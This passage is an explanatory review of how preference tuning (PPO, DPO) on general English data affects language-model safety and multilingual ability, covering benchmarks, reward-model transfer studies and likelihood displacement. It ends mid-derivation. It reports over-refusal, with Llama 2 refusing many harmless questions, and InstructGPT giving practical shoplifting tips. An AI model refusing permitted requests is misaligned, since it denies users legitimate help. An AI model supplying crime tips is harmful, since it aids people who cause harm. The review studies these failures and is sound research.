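# How preference tuning on general instruction data affects safety and multilingual ability

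## Preference tuning and how transfer is tested

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and adjust the model to favour the better kind. Public collections of these pairs mostly cover everyday requests, such as explaining a concept, rewriting a passage or fixing code, and most of the text is in English. People also ask the finished models for help with crimes, and some write to them in languages such as Bengali or Swahili.

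Researchers disagree about how preference tuning on ordinary English requests affects a model's safety and its ability in other languages. Some find that it improves them, others find that it weakens them, and a third group thinks the outcome depends on which preference pairs are used. Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it may not hold for the largest commercial models. Most developers of frontier models do not disclose their preference pairs (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, *When Data Is the Algorithm*), so outsiders cannot rerun the preference tuning with one thing changed.

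### The order of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions, and may well respond to one question with several more.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage when they built InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. After SFT the model behaves like an assistant, but it hasn't been shown any answers to avoid.

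Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model ranks or scores several answers to the same prompt. These relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, according to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. One ranking also yields many comparisons. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers per prompt, and nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. The judgments are noisy, however, and the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

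The starting model is the model just before this third stage, usually the SFT model. Every change that preference tuning makes has to be measured against it.

### A preference pair

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a widely used open collection of rated model answers, from 63,967 prompts in six existing sources. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

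One of the prompts asks about vitamin D. Two of its four answers, in paraphrase, make this pair:

| Part of the pair | Content | GPT-4's rating for instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What is the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements? | |
| Chosen answer (Llama-2-70B-Chat) | It depends on the person. A list covers mornings, sun exposure, meals that contain fat and a steady routine, then warns that too much vitamin D can be harmful. | 5 |
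| Rejected answer (Falcon-40B-Instruct) | Morning or afternoon is a good rule of thumb. Ask a healthcare professional about dosage. | 3 |

The usual method for turning the ratings into pairs, described in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), labels the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. A rejected answer may therefore be good. Another model's answer to the vitamin D question also scored 5 on instruction-following, and Djuhera and colleagues note that the two answers in some UltraFeedback pairs have identical scores.

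This pair is entirely in English and has nothing to do with crime. Training on it would encourage thoroughness, a certain layout, and perhaps a little caution, because of the overdose warning. If such pairs change how a model responds to a request for bomb-making instructions, the effect is indirect.

### The reward model and PPO

The older method trains a second model to stand in for the judge. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of pairs. The reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, with parameters $\phi$, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training minimises this loss:

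$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss.

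The language model then trains against those scores. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, as Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write it. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a frozen copy of the starting model. The objective is:

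$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

In this formula, $x\sim\mathcal{D}$ means that the prompts come from the collection, and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the model being trained generates the answers. The first term favours answers with high scores, and the second is the penalty for drift. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the model drifts further. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

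Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model could drift toward strange answers that the reward model overrates, since a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty matters for transfer tests too, because it holds the model close to the starting model on the training prompts, but the formula contains no term for harmful requests or Swahili prompts unless $\mathcal{D}$ includes them.

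Because text comes in discrete tokens, ordinary gradient methods cannot optimise this objective directly. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, optimises it through repeated rounds in which the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring answers more likely. In their main version, Ouyang and colleagues added a term for predicting pretraining text to counter declines in performance on standard language benchmarks.

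### DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. In words, the best model is the starting model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward answers. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the reward model's loss subtracts one from the other. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Its only ingredient is each answer's log-ratio,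 $\lambda_\theta$. If $q$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and $q_0$ is the probability that the starting model gives it, then

$$\lambda_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{q}{q_0}$$

The fraction compares the model now with the model at the start. The loss, averaged over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\lambda_\theta(x,y_w)-\lambda_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$ The drift penalty has not gone away. The reference model carries it implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it.

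Before the first DPO training step, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=-\log 0.5\approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some training, with $\beta=0.1$, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 (about seven times as likely as before) and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −3 (about a twentieth as likely). The margin is then $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$, and since $\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.622$, the loss is about 0.474. Each pair's gradient is also weighted by $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.38 for this pair. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

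Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same margin and loss, even though both answers would be less likely than at the start of training. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it is one way DPO might do damage.

Values of $\beta$ can be compared across papers only when the loss is the same. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) settled on 0.01 in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, while Djuhera and colleagues mostly used 5, with a variant of the loss that corrects for answer length.

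### What a transfer test measures

A transfer test asks whether tuning changed an ability that the tuning data did not target. The measure is a subtraction:

$$\Delta = S(\text{tuned model})-S(\text{starting model})$$

$S$ is the score on a benchmark. A positive $\Delta$ is an improvement on benchmarks where higher scores are better, and a deterioration on benchmarks that count failures.

Comparing a model before and after tuning is fair only if everything else stays the same, including the instructions that surround each question. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran Meta's Llama 2 chat model on a set of harmless questions with and without its original system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. With no training between the two runs, the model refused outright 38% of the questions with the prompt and 14% without it.

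People often compare a finished chat model with its pretrained base, because developers publish those two versions most reliably. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning, because it also includes the effect of SFT. Ivison and colleagues report a combined safety score, where higher is better, for one 13-billion-parameter model at all three stages. The Llama 2 base scored 32.7, the SFT model 91.8, and the SFT model after DPO on UltraFeedback 91.9. Preference tuning therefore accounted for only 0.1 points of the roughly 59-point gain.

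In that comparison, Ivison and colleagues tested the base model and the tuned models differently on the toxicity part of the score. They gave the base model raw text and cut its output at the first line break, whereas they gave the tuned models the prompt in a chat format and allowed up to 512 tokens of output.

A starting score of 91.8 also leaves at most 8.2 points to gain but far more to lose. A transfer test on a model that SFT has already made safe is therefore much better at detecting harm than benefit.

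Sampling error matters as well. On a benchmark of 250 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a two-point change on one such test, from one training run, is weak evidence that preference tuning had an effect.

### How untrained is "untrained"?

The definition assumes that the tuning data left the tested ability alone. In practice they rarely leave it alone entirely.

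HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), a collection of human judgments that Anthropic released in 2022, includes safety data, although people sometimes treat it as general dialogue data. One part ranks answers by helpfulness. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, and the less harmful answer is labeled as preferred. Cui and colleagues used only the helpfulness part, which has 118,263 pairs. Ivison and colleagues trained on the whole collection of 158,530 pairs, about a quarter of which are from the harmlessness part. An increase in refusals after training on the whole collection is therefore a direct effect of the safety data, not evidence of transfer.

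UltraFeedback comes much closer to general instruction data. Its four rated qualities do not include harmlessness, and Cui and colleagues state that they did not intentionally add safety conversations. They warn that models tuned on it might still behave badly under adversarial prompts. But some of its prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by real users, and the pool of answering models includes the Llama 2 chat models, which were trained to refuse harmful requests. When Djuhera and colleagues had a large Llama model label five open preference collections, including UltraFeedback, it rated 95–98% of the samples as safe. In a set of about 61,000 pairs, the remainder would be roughly 1,200 to 3,000. The labels do not show whether the chosen answer in those pairs is the refusal or the helpful reply.

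The same applies to language. Djuhera and colleagues found that most of the collections were 96–99% English, which for a dataset of UltraFeedback's size would leave between 600 and 2,400 pairs in other languages. The exception was TuluDPO, a mixture of about 273,000 pairs built for the Tülu 3 models. Roughly 12% of it is in other languages, mainly French and German, so a better French score after tuning on TuluDPO comes partly from training on French, while a better Swahili score is closer to real transfer.

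Human judges can introduce safety preferences even when no prompts are about safety. InstructGPT was trained mostly on ordinary customer requests, and over 96% of its data was in English. Its labelers still considered whether outputs were potentially harmful, though their instructions for training data put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when the two conflicted.

Preference data sometimes includes prompts from the benchmarks used to test the tuned model. UltraFeedback draws prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, so a model tuned on the full collection has trained on part of that test. Ivison and colleagues used a version without those prompts. Cui and colleagues searched for overlaps with three other test sets, removed 48 items, and advised users to check for overlaps with their own benchmarks.

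### The benchmarks

Seven benchmarks recur in this literature. The direction of the score is a common source of confusion, because several of them count failures.

| Benchmark | What the model faces | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 that really are | More over-refusal, if the score is the refusal rate on the harmless questions; better discrimination, if it is the F1 score |
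| HarmBench | Several hundred requests for harmful help, either plain or inside automated attacks | Less safe, if the score is the attack success rate; some studies report the reverse |
| SORRY-Bench | About 450 harmful instructions, spread evenly over some 45 topics | Less safe: the score is the compliance rate |
| ToxiGen | Prompts that invite hateful statements about particular groups of people | Less safe: the score is the share of toxic output |
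| TyDiQA | Questions that native speakers of eleven languages wrote in their own language, usually with a passage that holds the answer | Better reading and answering in those languages |
| MGSM | 250 school-level maths problems, translated from English into ten languages | More problems solved |
| MultiJail | 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages | Less safe: the score is the share of unsafe answers |

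Some of the safety benchmarks do not measure refusal. On ToxiGen, Ivison and colleagues ask the model to continue a hateful text and use a classifier to check the continuation for toxicity, so a model can pass without refusing if it changes the subject.

The two language benchmarks are also scored differently. MGSM checks a final number, so it tests arithmetic reasoning together with language ability. TyDiQA usually compares the wording of an answer with a reference answer.

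MultiJail tests safety across languages. For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke models, and had native speakers translate them. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese each have a share above 1%; Arabic, Korean and Thai are between 0.1% and 1%; and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the low-resource languages, are below 0.1%.

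Each answer is machine-translated into English, and GPT-4 classifies it as safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). Only unsafe answers count against the model, so in a transfer test, the unsafe rate falls if tuning damages the model's Javanese so badly that it replies with nonsense. A lower unsafe rate therefore indicates better safety only if the share of invalid answers has not risen to match.

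### Refusal and over-refusal

The refusal rate on harmful prompts is similarly incomplete, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score despite being useless. XSTest measures over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 harmless questions for each of ten types, including words with two meanings (where to buy a can of coke), figures of speech, violence in video games, and private details of fictional characters. For contrast, they made small edits that turn safe questions into unsafe ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

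Their 2023 results show how much the two rates can differ. Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 22% in part. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral refused almost none of them, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. GPT-4 refused 6% of the harmless questions outright and complied with only one unsafe prompt. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to oversensitivity to particular words. This matters for transfer because a model that has only become more sensitive to the word "kill" will refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

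A rise in refusals after preference tuning can mean at least two things. If the refusal rate on harmful prompts goes from 80% to 90% and over-refusal stays at 5%, the model has probably become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. If over-refusal also rises, from 5% to 25%, the model may simply be refusing more of everything. A fall in refusals is ambiguous in the same way. XSTest alone cannot resolve this ambiguity, because it consists of single English sentences and its unsafe half is not intended as a full safety evaluation, so it needs to be paired with a test such as HarmBench or SORRY-Bench.

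Some studies combine results on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts into one score. Ivison and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were warranted) with recall (the share of unsafe prompts that the model refused). F1 penalises over-refusal less than one might expect. XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, so a model that refuses all of them has a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.62, while a model that refuses none scores 0. The combined score can therefore rise while the model becomes less useful, so refusal rates on safe and unsafe prompts need to be reported separately.

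## The case that general preference training helps untrained behaviour

Preference pairs about vitamin D and about broken code have little in common except that one answer in each pair gives the user more of what the prompt asks for. The case for beneficial transfer is that a model trained on tens of thousands of varied pairs gains little from learning facts about vitamins, whereas learning to work out what a request calls for and do it well helps it fit nearly all of them. Pretraining has already supplied the knowledge of other languages and tasks, and the drift penalty discourages training from overwriting it. If the model also represents a request in much the same way whatever its language, the new disposition should apply to requests in Korean and to tasks that no pair covered. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned what people want from an answer should also have learned that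 most people do not want it to help with a burglary.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2022. They thought InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions in general, because it could do so for code and for languages other than English, both of which were rare in its tuning data. A language classifier labelled 96% of the data as English, but they suspected the true share was 99% or more, which would leave at most about 1,100 of some 110,000 examples for all other languages.

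Ouyang and colleagues' evidence on languages other than English is almost entirely anecdotal. They did not measure how well InstructGPT follows instructions in these languages, and they published two samples, from prompts picked to illustrate the behaviour. One prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 responded with three more story prompts, whereas InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Given much the same request in Swedish, it wrote the story in English, apart from the Swedish word for frog.

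In the paper's only test involving another language, the PPO models did worse than the SFT model. The test was French-to-English translation, scored by overlap with a reference translation. The largest SFT model scored 36.9, while the PPO model scored 24.2, or 34.3 with an added term for predicting pretraining text. The SFT model is only an approximate baseline, because PPO started from a separate model with a shorter round of SFT.

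They also tested toxicity by having the models continue 5,000 sentence openings, many of them offensive, and scoring the continuations with an automatic classifier. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the average toxicity scores of the 175-billion-parameter models; lower is better.

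| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| SFT | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| PPO | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| PPO with pretraining term (InstructGPT) | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no better without the instruction. Human raters saw the same pattern. But the SFT model did about as well as InstructGPT with the respectful instruction and better without it, so preference tuning does not seem to have reduced toxicity. The SFT model's low toxicity scores may overstate how well it did, since raters found its continuations the least plausible, perhaps because some were very short or degenerate. Preference tuning did increase the effect of the instruction, with the toxicity gap between the respectful and offensive conditions rising from 0.057 for the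 SFT model to 0.204 for InstructGPT.

That is good evidence for a general disposition to do what the prompt asks, but this disposition also raises safety concerns. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause real harm. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical tips.

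### Two routes to another language

English preferences could improve a model's Korean by two routes.

One way preference training can transfer between languages is through the reward model. Developers train the reward model on English pairs, use it to score answers to Korean prompts, and tune the language model on those scores. The language model does train on Korean in this case, but the reward model's ability to tell better answers from worse ones carries over from English.

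The other route involves only the tuned model. Training it only on English prompts and answers also improves its Korean, because the model uses much of the same internal computation for both languages.

Strictly, only a study of this direct generalisation tests transfer. If Korean scores rise after tuning on Korean prompts, the tuning data targeted Korean, whether people or a model judged the responses. The distinction matters in practice because DPO on a fixed English collection such as UltraFeedback uses no Korean prompts and no reward model to judge Korean responses, so any benefit to Korean must come from direct generalisation. The same is largely true of InstructGPT's French story about a frog.

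### English reward models in other languages

Most of the favourable evidence concerns the reward model. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve answers in another. They mainly tested summarisation in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, with a 3.7-billion-parameter model, but also tried open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian.

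The experiments used the rewards in two ways, PPO and best-of-n. Best-of-n draws many answers from the SFT model (64 in most tests) and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. It leaves the language model unchanged, so it tests only the reward model. Both methods were evaluated by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new answer to the SFT model's answer, so 50% means no improvement.

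With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-64 summaries chosen by the English reward model won 53% to 70% of comparisons in the five other languages. In each language, this was a higher win rate than a reward model trained in that language achieved. With PPO, the English reward model's win rates were 52% to 61%, always within one point of the same-language model's. English ratings were therefore about as useful as ratings in the target language for training the summariser.

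Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in another language can do better because the language model has less chance to exploit the reward model's quirks. If a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish words, a model writing in Spanish can learn to use them, but it can't exploit a similar quirk about English words. The supporting evidence is thin, since word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when reward models judged their own language and 63% when they judged another.

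Human raters also preferred the PPO-trained Spanish summaries, 65.9% of the time when training used the English reward model and 62.7% when it used the Spanish one. With 250 comparisons each, that difference is within sampling error. The dialogue results were more mixed. The abstract's figure of more than 70% is for English answers selected with a Spanish reward model. Raters preferred Spanish answers selected with the English reward model in only 52.0% of 100 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

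Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, made a stronger claim for English, using newer models. They machine-translated about 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from two multilingual 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. They tested the reward models on a translated version of RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the reward model has to score the better answer higher.

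The English reward models beat the target-language ones by 3–4% on average, according to the paper's summary. The table shows the advantage in percentage points, first for Llama and then for Qwen.

| Test language | Average | Ordinary chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 / +2.6 | +7.2 / +2.0 | +1.3 / +3.5 | +6.9 / +5.4 |
| Italian | +6.0 / +3.2 | +7.6 / +6.1 | +0.2 / +2.7 | +9.4 / +3.2 |
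| Korean | +4.3 / +4.3 | +0.2 / +2.3 | +3.4 / +4.5 | +12.9 / +12.2 |
| Chinese | +4.6 / +2.8 | −14.0 / −11.1 | +1.4 / +2.5 | +26.7 / +16.9 |

(The average also includes a category of harder chat, where the differences were mostly small.)

Much of the advantage comes from the reasoning category, which consists of maths and code. Without it, the average lead shrinks from about 4 points to about 1.5, and the English reward models fall behind in Chinese. The English reward models also learned from original text, while the others learned from machine translations, so some of the gap may reflect translation errors, which could be especially damaging in code and maths. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by using ratings from people who judged text in each language, and they found no English advantage with PPO.

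Hong and colleagues explain their result by what training does to the model's internal representations. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and stacked the five resulting vectors of activations into a matrix. They then computed

$$f=\frac{s_1}{s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4+s_5}$$

where $s_1$ to $s_5$ are the matrix's singular values in descending order, which measure how far the vectors spread in different directions. If all five vectors point the same way, $f$ is 1. If they are equally long and at right angles to one another, it is 0.2. Training on English left $f$ closest to its value in the original model, and training on Korean raised it most. Their interpretation is that the original model already encodes each language well, and that English training preserves this encoding while training on other languages flattens it. The pattern fits, but it is a correlation across five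 training languages and two models, and noisy translated data could have caused both the flattening and the lower accuracy.

They then used the reward models to build preference pairs for DPO. They translated 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts into each target language, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write four answers to each, and paired the highest- and lowest-scored answers. Tuning with the English reward model raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in all four languages, by as much as 9.3 points in Spanish. It did as well as tuning with the target-language reward model in Chinese and better in the other three languages. The gains are evidence that English preferences can help in other languages, but they came through the reward model, because the Qwen model itself trained on prompts and answers in the target languages.

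An English reward model can beat one trained in the target language and still be much less accurate there than on English. The Llama-based model was right on 90% of English pairs, 79% of Spanish pairs and 70% of Chinese pairs. *Relic* (2025), a study of Indic languages, found that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable on low-resource ones. *mR3* (2025) reports that a family of reward models trained only on English led on the English benchmark but fell behind on multilingual ones. *Themis* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes findings that range from strong interference between languages to positive transfer.

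The base model probably accounts for some of this spread. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, used a newer reward model trained on English-only preference data but built on a multilingual base model, Qwen3-8B. This reward model picked the better answer 88.2% of the time across 23 languages, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4o. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), which takes its reward signal from a model already tuned in English, also reports rising win rates in three lower-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Thai.

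### Tuning on English alone

Fewer studies have tested direct generalisation. The clearest test is in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, by Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024). They started with Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from Cohere that had gone through SFT in 23 languages but, unusually, no preference tuning, so earlier preference tuning could not affect the results. They tuned it on 50,000 general prompts, either all in English or divided equally among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. They used both DPO and RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared the tuned model's answers with the starting model's.

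In languages absent from the preference data, the model tuned only on English won 46.3% of comparisons, and the model tuned on five languages won up to 54.9%. Dang and colleagues describe the English-only result as an improvement. A win rate below 50% can be an improvement because ties don't count as wins, but here more than 7.4% of comparisons would have to be ties. The improvement is therefore probably small.

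The training method also mattered, with RLOO's win rate on unseen languages up to 8.3 points higher than DPO's. Some of the benefit of the five-language data may also be specific to how Dang and colleagues built it. For each non-English prompt, one of the two answers was a machine translation, which their reward model usually ranked lower. Those pairs therefore trained the model to avoid stilted translated prose, which English pairs could not do.

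Zhang and colleagues provide a second test, although they tuned on seven European languages rather than English alone. After DPO, a 9-billion-parameter model improved by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish, none of which were in the tuning data. Gains that small could be noise, and the tuning data did include Danish and Spanish, which are closely related to these languages. SFT on translated answers to the same prompts had a much larger effect, lowering the three scores by between 5 and 8 points. When a Qwen model judged answers to open-ended prompts, the DPO-tuned model also beat its starting model in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, which were not in the tuning data either.

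These results fit with reports that some multilingual benchmark scores rise after mostly English alignment. Together they suggest that preference tuning generalises directly but modestly to other languages in models of 8 or 9 billion parameters that already handle those languages.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with checkable answers seems to transfer more strongly. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models in one language at a time, for eleven languages, and found that much of the improvement carried over to the others. English was often not the best language to train in. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali helped Chinese the most. If that also holds for preferences, English is commonly used more because English data is plentiful than because the language has any special advantage.

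### Better answers and safer answers

One objection is that the tests of tuned models in other languages measured only how well the models answered ordinary requests, and a model that gets better at writing summaries in Vietnamese may also get better at writing phishing emails in Vietnamese.

Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that harmlessness is part of what people prefer, and that it transfers across languages with other preferences through reward models. In some support of this, Hong and colleagues found that English reward models beat target-language ones on safety in all eight comparisons and judged 83–89% of the safety pairs correctly. But they included SafeRLHF and WildGuard, two collections built to teach safety, in the training data, and they did not test whether the tuned models refused harmful requests. The finding that English pairs about toxicity reduce toxic output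 in 17 languages is limited in the same way, because those pairs target toxicity. These results suggest that safety preferences can transfer across languages once a model has learned them, but not that a model can learn them from general instruction data.

Another reply is that a model that follows instructions better is easier to make safe, because a developer can instruct it to be safe. The natural example is InstructGPT's scores when told to be respectful, but the SFT model scored nearly the same. Telling the model to be offensive worked far better on InstructGPT than on the SFT model, so greater obedience helps anyone writing a prompt, including someone who wants offensive output.

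The difficulty is that "what the request calls for" can mean either what the user literally asks for or what a thoughtful person would want the model to do. The two are the same for a question about vitamin D but differ when the request is harmful, and harmful requests are rare in general instruction data. A model cannot learn which meaning to follow from preference pairs where both favour the same response. If a model refuses to help burglars after tuning on such data, the refusals must come largely from the starting model or from the few pairs that involve harm.

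## The case that it harms abilities it does not train

If a model's refusals come from its starting model, preference tuning on everyday requests can preserve or erode them but can do little to add to them, because few of the examples involve refusing. The pessimistic view is that it erodes them. Preference tuning rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, which in general instruction data is mostly thoroughness, accuracy, layout and getting on with the task. Training for these qualities changes parameters that the model also uses to refuse to help with a burglary or to answer a question in Swahili. If those changes damage either ability, later training steps don't repair it, because none of the preference pairs test it.

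Preference tuning may be more likely to damage refusal than language ability. English preference pairs about vitamins don't discourage good Swahili, so any damage to Swahili would be incidental. But answers that engage with a request are usually preferred to answers that don't, and a model that learns this from tens of thousands of harmless requests may apply it to harmful ones. The argument that tuning harms abilities it does not train could explain two results in open models from the Allen Institute for AI. After preference tuning, Tülu 2 scored lower on TyDiQA, and Tülu 3's jailbreak resistance (the share of disguised harmful requests that a model declines) fell.

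### What the DPO loss leaves unconstrained

The drift penalty is meant to prevent this by keeping the model close to its starting point, but DPO's loss compares the model with its starting version only on the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair. If the training data contains no requests for bomb-making instructions, the model's reply to one could change completely without affecting the loss.

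Even for the two answers in the pair, only the difference between their log-ratios counts, so −2 and −7 give the same margin and the same loss as the +2 and −3 of the earlier example. With −2 and −7, though, the chosen answer is only about a seventh as likely as it was before training, and the rejected one about a thousandth as likely. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so other answers have gained what these two lost. Suppose the starting model gave each of the two answers a probability of 10%. (A real answer of a hundred words has a far smaller probability, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

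| Answer | Before training | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −2 and −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 10% | 73.9% | 1.4% |
| Rejected | 10% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| All others together | 80% | 25.6% | 98.6% |

The loss does not distinguish between the last two columns. It also does not depend on what the other answers are, so they could be better than the chosen answer or gibberish.

PPO limits drift more strictly because it measures drift on the answers the model currently writes. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that when the preference pairs cover too few of the possible answers, a model trained with DPO can end up infinitely far from its starting model by this measure, whereas PPO-style training limits the distance. They also built a hybrid that adds to DPO a penalty for drift on the model's own answers. On a summarisation task, the hybrid beat DPO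 and stayed closer to the starting model.

But PPO also takes its prompts from the training collection. If that collection contains no harmful requests, the penalty can protect the model's answers to such requests only indirectly, to the extent that the model uses the same parameters for harmless and harmful requests.

### Likelihood displacement

Preference tuning often makes the chosen answers less likely even as the loss falls, an effect called likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

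They first produced the catastrophic kind in a very simple setting, with one-token answers and a single training prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

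The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It stores a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, and the token's score is the inner product of $W_z$ with the hidden state, a vector that the model computes from the text so far. Training on a pair of one-token answers pushes the hidden state in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. For any third token $z$, the log-probability then changes at a rate of

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\;=\;c\,\big\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big\rangle+k$$

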